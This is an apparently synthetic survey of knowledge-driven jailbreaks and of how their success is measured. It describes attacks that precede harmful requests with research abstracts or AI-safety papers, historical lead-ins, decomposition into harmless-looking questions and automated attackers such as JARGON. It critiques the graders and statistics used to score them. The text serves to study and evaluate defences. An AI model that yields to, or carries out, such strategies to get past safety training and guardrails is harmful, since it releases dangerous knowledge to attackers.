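# Knowledge-driven jailbreaks of language models and the defences against them

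## What knowledge-driven jailbreaks are and which kinds of knowledge they use

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon or stealing an identity. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to answer one of these requests anyway. Many jailbreaks rely on the form of the input, such as strange strings of characters, a cipher, or an invented persona for the model to play. A *knowledge-driven jailbreak* uses factual or expert knowledge. For example, an attacker might put a genuine scientific paper into the conversation before asking the question, begin with history and work towards the present, or gather the answer from several small questions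 that each seem harmless.

### Training, refusals and guardrails

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build a language model. They first pre-train it to predict text from a vast corpus, much of it from the internet, and the model learns many facts in the process. They then train it on a much smaller set of examples in which people have marked the answers they prefer, judging by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. *Safety training* is the part of this later training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or limit its answers to them. A reply that declines a request, usually with a short apology, is a *refusal*.

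Many developers also add a *guardrail*, a separate filter or monitor that checks the model's input, its output, or the conversation as a whole. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether the guardrail or the model itself stopped a request. In *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed research papers in conversations with commercial models, and the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series returned empty replies to certain papers, some of them on viruses. The researchers attributed this to a classifier that screens text before the model receives it. They ran that experiment on other models because they could learn nothing about a model's own training from an empty reply.

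*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak formally. Given a prompt P that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid, the attacker submits a changed prompt, P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. This definition fits knowledge-driven attacks a little loosely, because in some of them the attacker never submits a reworded P, but instead asks several other questions and works out the answer to P from the replies.

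### Who the attacker is

Most studies assume the attacker has ordinary access to the model, through a chat window or an API, the interface other software uses to send it messages. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt assume the attacker can try again after a refusal but cannot see the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold the model's knowledge. The attacker also cannot edit the developer's standing instructions or alter earlier messages. Researchers call this black-box access. It excludes people who download a model with open weights and change the weights directly. They have little need of the methods described here.

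In *The Trojan Knowledge*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) also assume black-box access, and that attackers "typically seek information they lack". They criticise older methods of splitting up a forbidden question because someone had to plan the split in advance, which takes much of the expertise the attacker wanted.

If the assumption is right, a successful attack is also less useful, because a person who lacks the knowledge has trouble telling a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt did not score answers for accuracy, though they remark that the answers often appeared accurate. The experiments also favour the attacker because, in the work of Hung and colleagues, in that of Wei, Niu and colleagues, and in *TombRaider*, by Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025), another language model writes the questions and adjusts them as the conversation goes on. These attacks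 need only ordinary access to the target model, but they are often more persistent than an ordinary person would be.

*Knowledge-to-Jailbreak* (Tu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that users who are not attacking the model may inadvertently supply it with hazardous knowledge, for example by uploading a chemistry book and asking about it.

### Why the knowledge is still there to be found

A developer might train a quiz assistant never to name the capital of Australia. The assistant would then decline when asked directly, but this training would only have taught it to refuse one sort of question. It would not have removed what the assistant had learned about Canberra in pre-training, so somebody who asks where the Australian parliament sits may well get the answer.

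Real safety training likewise teaches models "when to withhold information, not how to forget it", according to Hung and colleagues. They claim that restricted knowledge stays in the weights and comes back under the right conditions, citing earlier research on *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge.

Even a developer who could delete knowledge cleanly would still have to decide which knowledge to delete. *Dual-use knowledge* serves legitimate work as well as harm. For example, the dose at which a medicine becomes dangerous is useful to both a pharmacologist and a poisoner. Hung and colleagues give security researchers who discuss software flaws and biosecurity experts who read about pathogens as further examples. A model that refused all such requests would be of little use in these professions, so developers leave the knowledge in and rely on the model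 to judge who is asking and why from little more than the text of the conversation.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes how this judgement worked in practice. Traditional refusal training treated each request as safe or unsafe, and the model was to comply in full or refuse outright. This works well when people state a harmful purpose but badly when the purpose is unclear. Yuan and colleagues show o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, fully answering one wording of a technical request and refusing another that asked for exactly the same information. They sort requests into benign, dual-use and malicious, where a dual-use request seems legitimate but could do harm if the answer were detailed enough to act on. They concede that intent is rather subjective to grade, even with written criteria. OpenAI responded by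 shifting the training towards judging the answer rather than guessing the intent.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how unreliable the guess is by holding the task fixed and changing only the apparent purpose. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, giving five wordings of the same ambiguous request. Across 20 models, all five wordings received safe answers in 53% of the sets on average, and unsafe answers in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the outcome changed with the wording, although the meaning and the ambiguity were supposed to stay the same.

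Models sometimes answer unsafely because they don't notice the risk, but they also do so when they can recognise it. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked what sort of response would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so they had given too much away on requests they could classify correctly. Models were also less consistent on requests for explanation or troubleshooting than on requests for a plan or procedure. This matters because knowledge-driven jailbreaks often look like requests for an explanation.

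Answers that stayed general were often unsafe too. The grader marked 58% of answers unsafe when the model kept to the risky topic but discussed it at a high level, compared with 52% when it answered the request directly and 19% when it first turned the request into a safer task. These figures don't show that vagueness is worse than detail, since models may well give vaguer answers to riskier prompts. But a general explanation of how something works can evidently convey much of the useful content.

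These percentages need some care because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Uppaal and colleagues compared their grader with four human annotators. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its mean error against the human average was about 0.2 for benign and malicious prompts but 0.78 for dual-use prompts, where a single human differed from the other three by 0.56. The dual-use prompts were therefore hard for the people and the grader as well as for the models. I would not rely on the exact split between safe and unsafe, but the instability under rewording is large enough to take seriously.

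### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The standard account of why safety training fails predates most of this work. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes in 2023, when the leading models were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A request can make these objectives conflict, so that refusing would go against the rest of the training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested this with instructions that ruled out the usual phrasing of a refusal. GPT-4 then gave on-topic answers to 25% of 32 harmful prompts. When they reversed the instructions, it gave none, which suggests that the content of the instructions, not their mere presence, caused the answers.

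*Mismatched generalisation* arises because pre-training covers far more than safety training, so the model has knowledge and abilities that no safety example addressed. The 2023 demonstration used Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. GPT-4 could follow requests in Base64, and it answered some harmful ones that it refused in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't have this vulnerability because it mostly could not follow requests in Base64.

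From this they argued that scale alone would fix neither problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, whatever the model's size, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. They called instead for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, or "safety-capability parity". They could confirm the two causes only indirectly, because the companies did not disclose how they trained their models. Training has changed since those experiments, but researchers still usually explain jailbreaks in terms of these two causes. Peláez-González and colleagues keep both and add a third, lack of robustness, for cases where small changes to a prompt make the model fail because its training included too few similar harmful examples.

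Neither of these papers sorts attacks by the knowledge they use, so matching causes to kinds of knowledge requires inference. Specialist material best fits competing objectives. Hung and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate technical fluency with legitimate purposes because training rewards helpful answers to sophisticated questions. The reward for helping an expert then conflicts with the reward for caution. Peláez-González and colleagues similarly classify a harmful request disguised as an educational one under competing objectives. Safety research works the same way but applies to more kinds of harm, because its literature discusses every kind in a tone of professional concern.

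Obscure encyclopaedic knowledge is a much clearer case of mismatched generalisation. Tu and colleagues observe that safety tests mostly cover widely known dangers and leave out rare, specialised ones. Safety training probably has the same bias, in which case a model learns rare facts without learning to be careful with them. Historical questions seem to belong here too, though arguably a model answers them because it is meant to teach history well, which is a competing objective.

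Connected facts are a difficult case. In the quiz example, a player might ask where the Australian parliament sits, then where the High Court sits, then where most of the embassies are. Each reply is acceptable by ordinary standards, but nothing considered the questions together. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced the term "mismatched generalisation" for unfamiliar inputs. Applying it here, on the ground that refusals learned from single requests fail to extend to a whole conversation, stretches the term because these inputs are familiar.

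### The kinds of knowledge

Knowledge-driven jailbreaks have no standard taxonomy. Peláez-González and colleagues classify attacks by the weakness they exploit, and knowledge is not among their four categories. Researchers who develop the attacks also classify them differently from one another. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *StealthGraph*, classify their method as prompt obfuscation, which rewrites an openly harmful question into an indirect one. The work of Wei, Niu and colleagues belongs to the literature on *decomposition*, which means seeking a forbidden answer through several questions that each look harmless. Ding and colleagues describe their approach as extracting what the model already knows, in contrast to methods that hide the user's intent. The following table draws its grouping from these papers, and its last column is the inference just described.

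| Kind of knowledge | Where it comes from | Effect on refusal | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist domain material, such as the abstract of a chemistry paper | The attacker supplies it from published literature | Refusals weaken mainly for requests in the same field (Hung and colleagues) | Competing objectives |
| Research on AI safety itself | The attacker supplies it from published literature | Refusals weaken across many unrelated kinds of harm (Hung and colleagues) | Competing objectives |
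| Historical facts | The model recalls them | Models tend to answer the opening questions as plain history (Ding and colleagues) | Mostly mismatched generalisation |
| Connected facts that add up to a forbidden answer | The model recalls them one at a time | Each question looks harmless, so little sets off a refusal (Wei, Niu and colleagues) | Neither fits neatly |
| Encyclopaedia entries and knowledge graphs | Researchers take them from Wikipedia or Wikidata to generate test prompts | A relevant passage makes an answer likelier (Tu and colleagues); indirect specialist wording meets fewer refusals (Zheng and colleagues) | Mismatched generalisation |

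A *knowledge graph*, in the last row, is a database of things and the relations between them, such as that aspirin is a medication and that medication is part of medicine. Zheng and colleagues use one to find subjects for test questions in medicine, finance, law and education. They say they want a good dataset for safety evaluation, not the highest possible success rate, so their method is as much a way of writing tests as a way of attacking.

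The more useful division is between knowledge the attacker supplies and knowledge the attacker draws out of the model. A research paper placed in the conversation is supplied knowledge. Genuine specialist material like this, when it comes before a request, is called *domain context*. Historical and connected facts come from the model's own memory, and the attacker may start with only a topic. Encyclopaedia entries can belong to either group. Tu and colleagues put the passage next to the question, whereas a knowledge graph can shape a question without appearing in it.

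Supplied knowledge changes how the model treats the next request. The paper that the attacker pastes in need not contain the harmful answer, and a paper about AI safety generally has nothing to do with the chemistry or fraud the attacker then asks about. Any harmful content still comes from the model's weights. A bare claim to be a researcher is meant to have the same effect, but Hung and colleagues argue that newer models have learned to recognize this tactic, while real expert material gives the claim some support.

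Knowledge drawn from the model also has limits. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that historical information may be too outdated to do harm, so their method starts with history and moves on to the present day. Connected facts don't have that problem, but somebody has to combine them, and an error in one can ruin the result.

The two sources of knowledge present different tasks for a guardrail. It can inspect supplied material, and the empty replies that Hung and colleagues received show that some filters do. But those filters were crude: they stopped certain papers on viruses and let papers on AI safety through. A filter strict enough to stop both would also shut out safety researchers. When an attacker draws the knowledge out of the model a piece at a time, there may be no suspicious document to find, and the evidence of a harmful purpose lies in the order and direction of the questions.

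## How attack success is measured and what the figures leave out

Researchers usually report an attack's result as a single percentage, the *attack success rate*, whether the attack supplies knowledge or draws it out of the model. They run the attack on a list of harmful requests, or goals, and calculate the share for which at least one answer counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name is a little misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks. An attacker who succeeds on the fiftieth try scores the same as one who succeeds on the first.

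Human graders are slow and expensive, so most studies decide whether an attack succeeded by using a *judge model*, a language model that grades whether the answer is harmful. A cruder method, keyword matching, counts any answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a successful attack.

The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the answers in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its average success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a judge model with a detailed rubric. On one target model, 31 of the 50 final answers were merely the request translated back into English. But the classifier was stricter than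 the judge model on an attack that used fictional scenarios, with success rates of 0% and 37.3% respectively. A change of grader, such as the one in Knowledge-to-Jailbreak, can therefore change the measured success rate by itself.

### From refusals to graded scores

The rubric in that experiment came from Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They complained that most jailbreak papers claimed high success rates, often near 100%, and that perhaps most of these claims were exaggerated. Many of the supposed successes were empty, meaning the model neither refused nor said anything useful.

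StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of zero. For any other answer, the judge model rates how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c), each from 1 to 5, and the score is (s + c − 2) / 8. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 7/8, or about 0.88. Researchers use different thresholds for success. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.5, while other work uses 0.25.

StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is, which improves on keyword matching, but a convincing answer can be false. If the quiz assistant from the Canberra example explained at length, with dates, that the capital of Australia is Sydney, StrongREJECT would probably count the answer as a success.

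Other graders also don't establish whether an answer is correct. HarmBench, a widely used test set with its own classifier, counts an attempt at the harmful behaviour as a success even if the content is wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a newer method, JADES, which splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. This checks completeness better but doesn't establish that the sub-answers are true.

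Judge models also make mistakes in applying their own criteria. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open-weight models, ran a StrongREJECT judge over the output, and had people label 6,642 of the answers it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. Four other judge models did little better than chance on a balanced subset. These were hard cases because the sample no longer included obvious refusals, so the result does not mean that judge models get half of all answers wrong. The human labels measured compliance, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful.

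The same paper cites earlier findings that judge models respond more to malicious-sounding language than to genuine harmful knowledge. If so, a judge might score knowledge-driven jailbreaks wrongly in both directions, counting lurid nonsense as a successful attack and missing a correct harmful answer written like a textbook.

### Checking whether the answer is right

Correctness matters most when the attacker wants knowledge. Someone who wants an abusive poem can see whether the model has written one. An attacker who lacks the knowledge may not notice that a fluent answer is false, and loose grading doesn't catch the error either.

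Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, grade answers on whether they would work. An answer has to meet four criteria:

- It is relevant to the harmful purpose.
- Its claims are factually correct against reliable evidence.
- Its steps come in a workable order, where order matters.
- It is complete enough to be of use.

A bread recipe that puts the loaf in the oven before the dough has risen fails on order, even if every sentence in it is true. A recipe that leaves out the quantities probably fails on completeness.

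Their method, SEAV, applies these criteria in four stages. A judge model first breaks the answer into steps, keeping the original wording. It checks each step for accuracy and relevance with a web search. It then examines the steps in shuffled order, works out which depend on which, and compares those dependencies with the order in the answer. Finally, it scores from 0 to 1 whether a person could follow the answer and achieve the aim. Any score above 0.25 counts as a success, a fairly low threshold that the rubric describes as "minimally actionable".

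Wu and colleagues built two tests for graders. The first has 154 plausible but deliberately wrong answers that models gave instead of refusing, so a good grader should pass few of them. The second has 137 procedures from the website wikiHow, each with its steps in the original order, in another valid order, and in an order that breaks a dependency. A good grader should change its verdict only for the broken order.

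| Grader | Deliberately wrong answers passed | Verdicts changed by a valid reordering | Verdicts changed by a broken order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge model | 57.8% | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Judge model with web search | 57.1% | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 9.6% | 61.0% |

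StrongREJECT passed nearly all the wrong answers, and putting the steps out of order barely affected its verdicts. Web search made almost no difference to the plain judge model on the wrong answers, which suggests that access to evidence is not enough unless the grader checks the answer piece by piece. SEAV did best on the wrong answers but still passed 42.2% of them. Putting the steps out of order affected the verdicts of the plain judge with web search more than SEAV's, but that judge had passed only 60 of the 137 procedures before the steps were reordered, compared with 136 for SEAV.

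On 262 answers with ordinary human labels, SEAV matched the labels 91.6% of the time and StrongREJECT 92.0%, so SEAV was not simply harsher on all answers.

Wu and colleagues then regraded step-by-step answers that were labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public datasets. The number of successes fell from 51 to 25 in JailbreakBench, from 49 to 32 in WildGuardMix, and from 68 to 53 in GPTFuzz. In JailbreakQR, all 77 still counted as successes. Overall, 58 of the 245 answers, or about 24%, no longer counted as successes.

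This is good evidence that measured success often includes answers that wouldn't work, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The samples are small, and the re-grading could only lower the totals because it left out answers that the original graders had marked as failures. For JailbreakBench, three human annotators had unanimously called all 51 answers successes, and Wu and colleagues describe the differences as disagreements, not proven errors. SEAV also depends on a language model throughout, and its results vary with the model used. When they replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GLM-5, the share of deliberately wrong answers that passed fell from 42.2% to 18.2%.

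Completeness is the weakest of the four checks. In a follow-up audit, GLM-5 rated only 60.3% of the relevant answers as having enough specific detail. The share was highest, at 85.7%, among answers that models had deliberately made wrong, so detail is evidently a poor sign that an answer is true.

SEAV grades one answer at a time, so it does not apply to decomposition attacks. It can also understate the problem when a model should refuse however poor its answer would be, because even a wrong answer to a request for a chemical weapon is a failure of safety training.

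Human experts can check content more thoroughly, but this takes more effort. Three experts with matching backgrounds assessed each answer in the validation set of *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks. They used the literature and patent databases to separate workable harmful knowledge from invented science, then looked for practical obstacles to carrying it out, a level of checking that is rare in jailbreak studies.

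### The jailbreak tax

Researchers can also avoid the problem by using questions whose answers are known and harmless. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse to answer biology or mathematics questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. They produced the refusals by instructing the model, by training it further, and, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewording school maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training led it to refuse.

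The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's normal accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. Under an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the tax, or relative loss of accuracy, reached 91%, which leaves an accuracy of around 8%.

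The loss of accuracy reached 92%, but it varied enormously between attacks. Placing many example dialogues before the question reduced accuracy only slightly, as did a simple counter-instruction. The counter-instruction result shows that the original instruction to refuse had not itself damaged the model. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

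They also found that larger Llama models did not lose less. Newer evidence suggests that more capable models do lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Ciphers account for 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, and the stronger models lost less partly because they could decode ciphers that the weaker ones could not.

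Neither study tested attacks that work through expert knowledge, but their results suggest that the tax on such attacks is probably low. A knowledge-driven jailbreak typically uses plain language, so the model has nothing to decode. It also often asks the model to recall facts, and Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses on recall than on reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the question set that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. It would be unwise to assume that jailbroken answers are useless, but a low tax means only that they are about as good as the model's usual answers, which can be wrong.

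### What repeated attempts do to the figure

Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on a given request, and each attempt is independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. Counting any success in 20 attempts as a success therefore raises the reported rate from 10% to about 88% without improving the attack.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. If half the requests succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do, the average for one attempt is still 10%, but the rate after 20 attempts is only about 49%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as unknown and different for each request. Attempts may also depend on one another. When an attacking model learns from each refusal, as in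 Ding and colleagues' conversational attacks, later attempts may succeed more often than earlier ones.

Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 attempts per request, but the researchers who ran the comparison graded only one answer from the established method. Chouldechova and colleagues also put harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each, using a setting that makes answers more random. They recorded success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%, though that study used a somewhat different judge.

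Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with 100 attempts per request and the software's default settings. No request had succeeded on a single attempt under any of their three graders. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 50% under the judge model, and about 42% by one author's informal reading. These models are old and small, and current systems may well behave differently, but a study that allows an attack 50 attempts should allow the plain request 50 too. The same applies to studies that try repeated variants of a request, as Hung and colleagues did.

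Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge model wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as successful attacks, then 50 attempts at a request that the target model never fulfils will still produce at least one false success about 64% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in one comparison, where the attack that relied on mass sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives.

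### Prompts kept because they worked

A *selection effect* arises when the way researchers choose their examples affects the result. If 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of success, about 100 will work on the first run. A researcher who publishes those 100 as a test set can truthfully report that every prompt in it succeeded, but only about 10 would succeed on a second run, because the first successes were luck and each prompt still has a 10% chance.

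Real prompts differ in quality, so some of the surviving prompts will be better than average, and the success rate will usually fall less steeply on a second run. Measuring the fall requires running them again. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a demanding version of this test, in which a prompt counts only if every repeated attempt succeeds. Even a prompt that works 90% of the time would succeed 20 times in a row only about 12% of the time. This standard suits claims that an attack is reliable, but not estimates of danger, because a patient attacker needs only one success.

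Testing the prompts that worked on one model against a different model removes some of the luck, because a prompt that worked by chance the first time may not work again. The prompts are still not representative, because they were chosen for working on the first model, and they will tend to do best against models with similar weaknesses.

The choice of prompts can mislead in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks, including a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on prompts like these may only show that the model answered questions it should have answered.

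### Questions to ask of a reported figure

- Who graded the answers? If it was a judge model, did anyone compare it with people on this attack and this target model, and did the same judge also steer the attack?
- How many attempts did each goal get, counting separate conversations and rewrites, and how did the plain request do with the same number?
- Which prompts did the researchers keep, how many did they discard, and did they run the survivors again?
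- Did anyone check the content? A figure for answers that a competent person found correct and complete is worth much more than one for answers that merely sounded helpful, and it will usually be lower.

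## Experiments that vary the surrounding knowledge, and measurements inside the model

A high attack success rate doesn't show whether the expert material, the attacker's wording, or the number of tries weakened the model's refusal. Researchers can begin to separate these possible causes by keeping the harmful request fixed and changing the text around it. With open-weight models, they can also measure what happens inside the model as it processes the text.

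### One request, different papers

Hung and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They chose eight harmful requests on different subjects: chemical weapons, virus synthesis, software exploits, counterfeiting, organ trafficking, child safety, misinformation and fraud. They also found one related research paper for each subject. In each conversation, they gave the target model a paper's abstract, discussed it briefly, and then introduced a harmful request. They paired every abstract with every request, so a virology abstract came before the virus request in one conversation and before the counterfeiting request in another. They also tried a single paper about jailbreaks before each of the eight requests.

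A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each answer from 0 to 1. A score up to 0.2 meant a complete refusal and a score of 0.8 or more meant full compliance. Hung and colleagues averaged the scores from three runs of each conversation. The table below shows their published scores averaged across the eight subjects.

| Target model | Matching abstract | Mismatched abstract | Jailbreak paper |
|---|---|---|---|
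| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.88 |

On every model, a matching abstract scored 0.25 to 0.32 higher than a mismatched one. Hung and colleagues call this *vertical unlocking*, meaning that domain context weakens refusals mainly for harmful requests in its own field. The jailbreak paper scored even higher on average, although it was unrelated to seven or eight of the subjects. They call this *general unlocking* and attribute it to the wide range of threats discussed in the security research in the models' training data.

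Both effects have exceptions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.14 on the misinformation request after the matching abstract, while one mismatched pair on Llama 4 Scout scored 0.99, higher than any matching pair. The jailbreak paper had little effect on the child-safety request on Llama 4 Scout (0.25) or Gemini 3 Pro (0.34), though Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.96 on the same request.

The design also uses only one request and one paper per subject, so much of a matching score could come from an unusually suggestive abstract. Repeating the conversation three times evens out chance variation in the answers, but not the effect of the choice of paper. The published comparison has no scores for the requests alone, so it shows that matching abstracts do better than mismatched ones but not how much either kind changed the model's behaviour. Llama 4 Scout's average of 0.50 with irrelevant abstracts might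 mean that any academic discussion makes it less likely to refuse, or that it is poor at refusing these requests anyway.

### The full attack and its many attempts

Hung and colleagues then built JARGON, an automated attack in which another language model discusses a safety paper with the target model and works the harmful goal into the conversation. They tested it on seven models, using the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It succeeded on 93% of the goals with GPT-5.2 and 100% with each of the other six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The best earlier method they tested, X-Teaming, averaged 69.9%. X-Teaming did well on most of the open-weight and weaker commercial models but reached only 18% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% on Claude Opus 4.5.

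JARGON had many chances to succeed, however. Hung and colleagues allowed three retries per goal, two conversations per retry and four rounds per conversation, of which the first two were usually harmless. In each attacking round, the software tried eight versions of the question and kept the answer that the judge model scored as most harmful. With these settings, it could ask up to 96 attacking questions for a single goal. It also stored successful conversations and used them as examples for later goals, so its chances improved over time.

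In a smaller experiment, JARGON used one version per attempt instead of eight. Its success rate fell from 93% to 54% on GPT-5.2 and from 100% to 79% on Llama 4 Scout, below X-Teaming's 59% and 97% on the same models. JARGON's advantage over earlier attacks on GPT-5.2 therefore came largely from trying several versions. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate stayed at 100%, about twice the best earlier result of 48%, so its advantage there is clear even without the extra versions.

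This experiment removed the extra wordings and kept the paper, so it doesn't show how much the paper itself contributed. Hung and colleagues did try nine other papers (four on attacks, three on defences and two surveys of other safety topics), with 20 requests on each of four models. Success ranged from 85% to 100%, and the lowest figures all came from GPT-5.2 with papers about attacks. The subject within AI safety evidently made little difference, although a difference would be hard to detect when the attack succeeds almost every time. For the same reason, when they tested longer extracts, they had to use the judge model to rank answers against one another. On all three models they tried, it ranked answers after a full paper as more harmful than answers after an abstract, but a ranking doesn't show how much more harmful they were.

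Another reason to read the headline figure cautiously is that the software extracts the relevant content from a long conversation before grading. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a claim look more harmful than it was in context.

Rewording a harmful request can also be effective without any paper. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, rewrote 50 harmful requests as short questions a curious student might ask, averaging about 25 words. Each question succeeded on an average of 16.5 of 22 models. They counted successes mainly by keyword matching, which is lenient, and the questions succeeded on OpenAI's o3 less than 20% of the time. Still, if such short questions often work, the success of an attack that combines a paper with a reworded request can't all be attributed to the paper.

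### Which kinds of paper weaken refusals

In *Paper Summary Attack*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of text. They took ten papers from each of six fields, had GPT-4o summarise them, and placed a harmful question within the summary. The table gives the attack success rate for each field.

| Field of the papers | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
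| Physics | 15.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% | 0% |
| Chemistry | 25.6% | 32.4% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Psychology | 18.9% | 47.2% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Biology | 16.8% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Geography | 14.1% | 62.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Language-model safety | 28.0% | 72.9% | 52.5% | 25.8% |

Safety papers ranked first on all four models, which is consistent with general unlocking. But their lead over the next field was small on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, and wide only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, physics papers did nearly as well, although they rarely discuss wrongdoing. Lin and colleagues did not match questions to fields, so the table is not evidence for or against vertical unlocking.

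The success rates and average harm scores in this experiment are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues define a success as an answer with a harm score of 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. For chemistry papers on Llama 3.1, they report a success rate of 25.6% and an average score of 1.12, but if 25.6% of answers scored 5, the average would be at least about 2. They may have counted a question as a success if any of several tries worked, as they did in their main test. The ranking of the fields may well still hold, but small differences between them deserve little weight.

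Their main test used 100 questions and six papers per question, and it separated papers that propose attacks from papers that propose defences. The models reacted very differently:

- Llama 3.1 8B gave way on 31% of questions with attack papers and 100% with defence papers.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way on 0% with attack papers and 97% with defence papers.
- GPT-4o went the other way, with 92% for attack papers and 43% for defence papers.
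- DeepSeek-R1 gave way almost every time with both, 100% and 98%.

Lin and colleagues then left the papers as they were and changed the description, telling the model that an attack paper was about defence, or the reverse. Llama 3.1 reacted most strongly. Attack papers became much more effective under the defence label, and defence papers became much less effective under the attack label. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reacted to the label. This is the most informative result in the study because the apparent purpose of the text changed while its technical content and length stayed almost the same. Hung and colleagues found no such difference with newer models, though their attack made many more attempts, which could have hidden one.

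### Attention and activations in Qwen3-8B

When a language model processes text, it gives each earlier piece a numerical weight, called *attention*, which determines how much that piece influences the result. If a refusal depends on a few harmful words, a drop in attention to those words might explain a jailbreak. Hung and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with 20 harmful requests in three conditions.

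In the first condition, the researchers made the request alone. The model attended strongly to the harmful words and refused. In the second, they held the same academic discussion that JARGON uses, then made the request in its original wording. Attention to the harmful words stayed high, and the model still refused in the published example. Attention fell only in the third condition, when they reworded the request to fit the discussion, and the model complied. The researchers conclude that context length alone cannot explain the attack.

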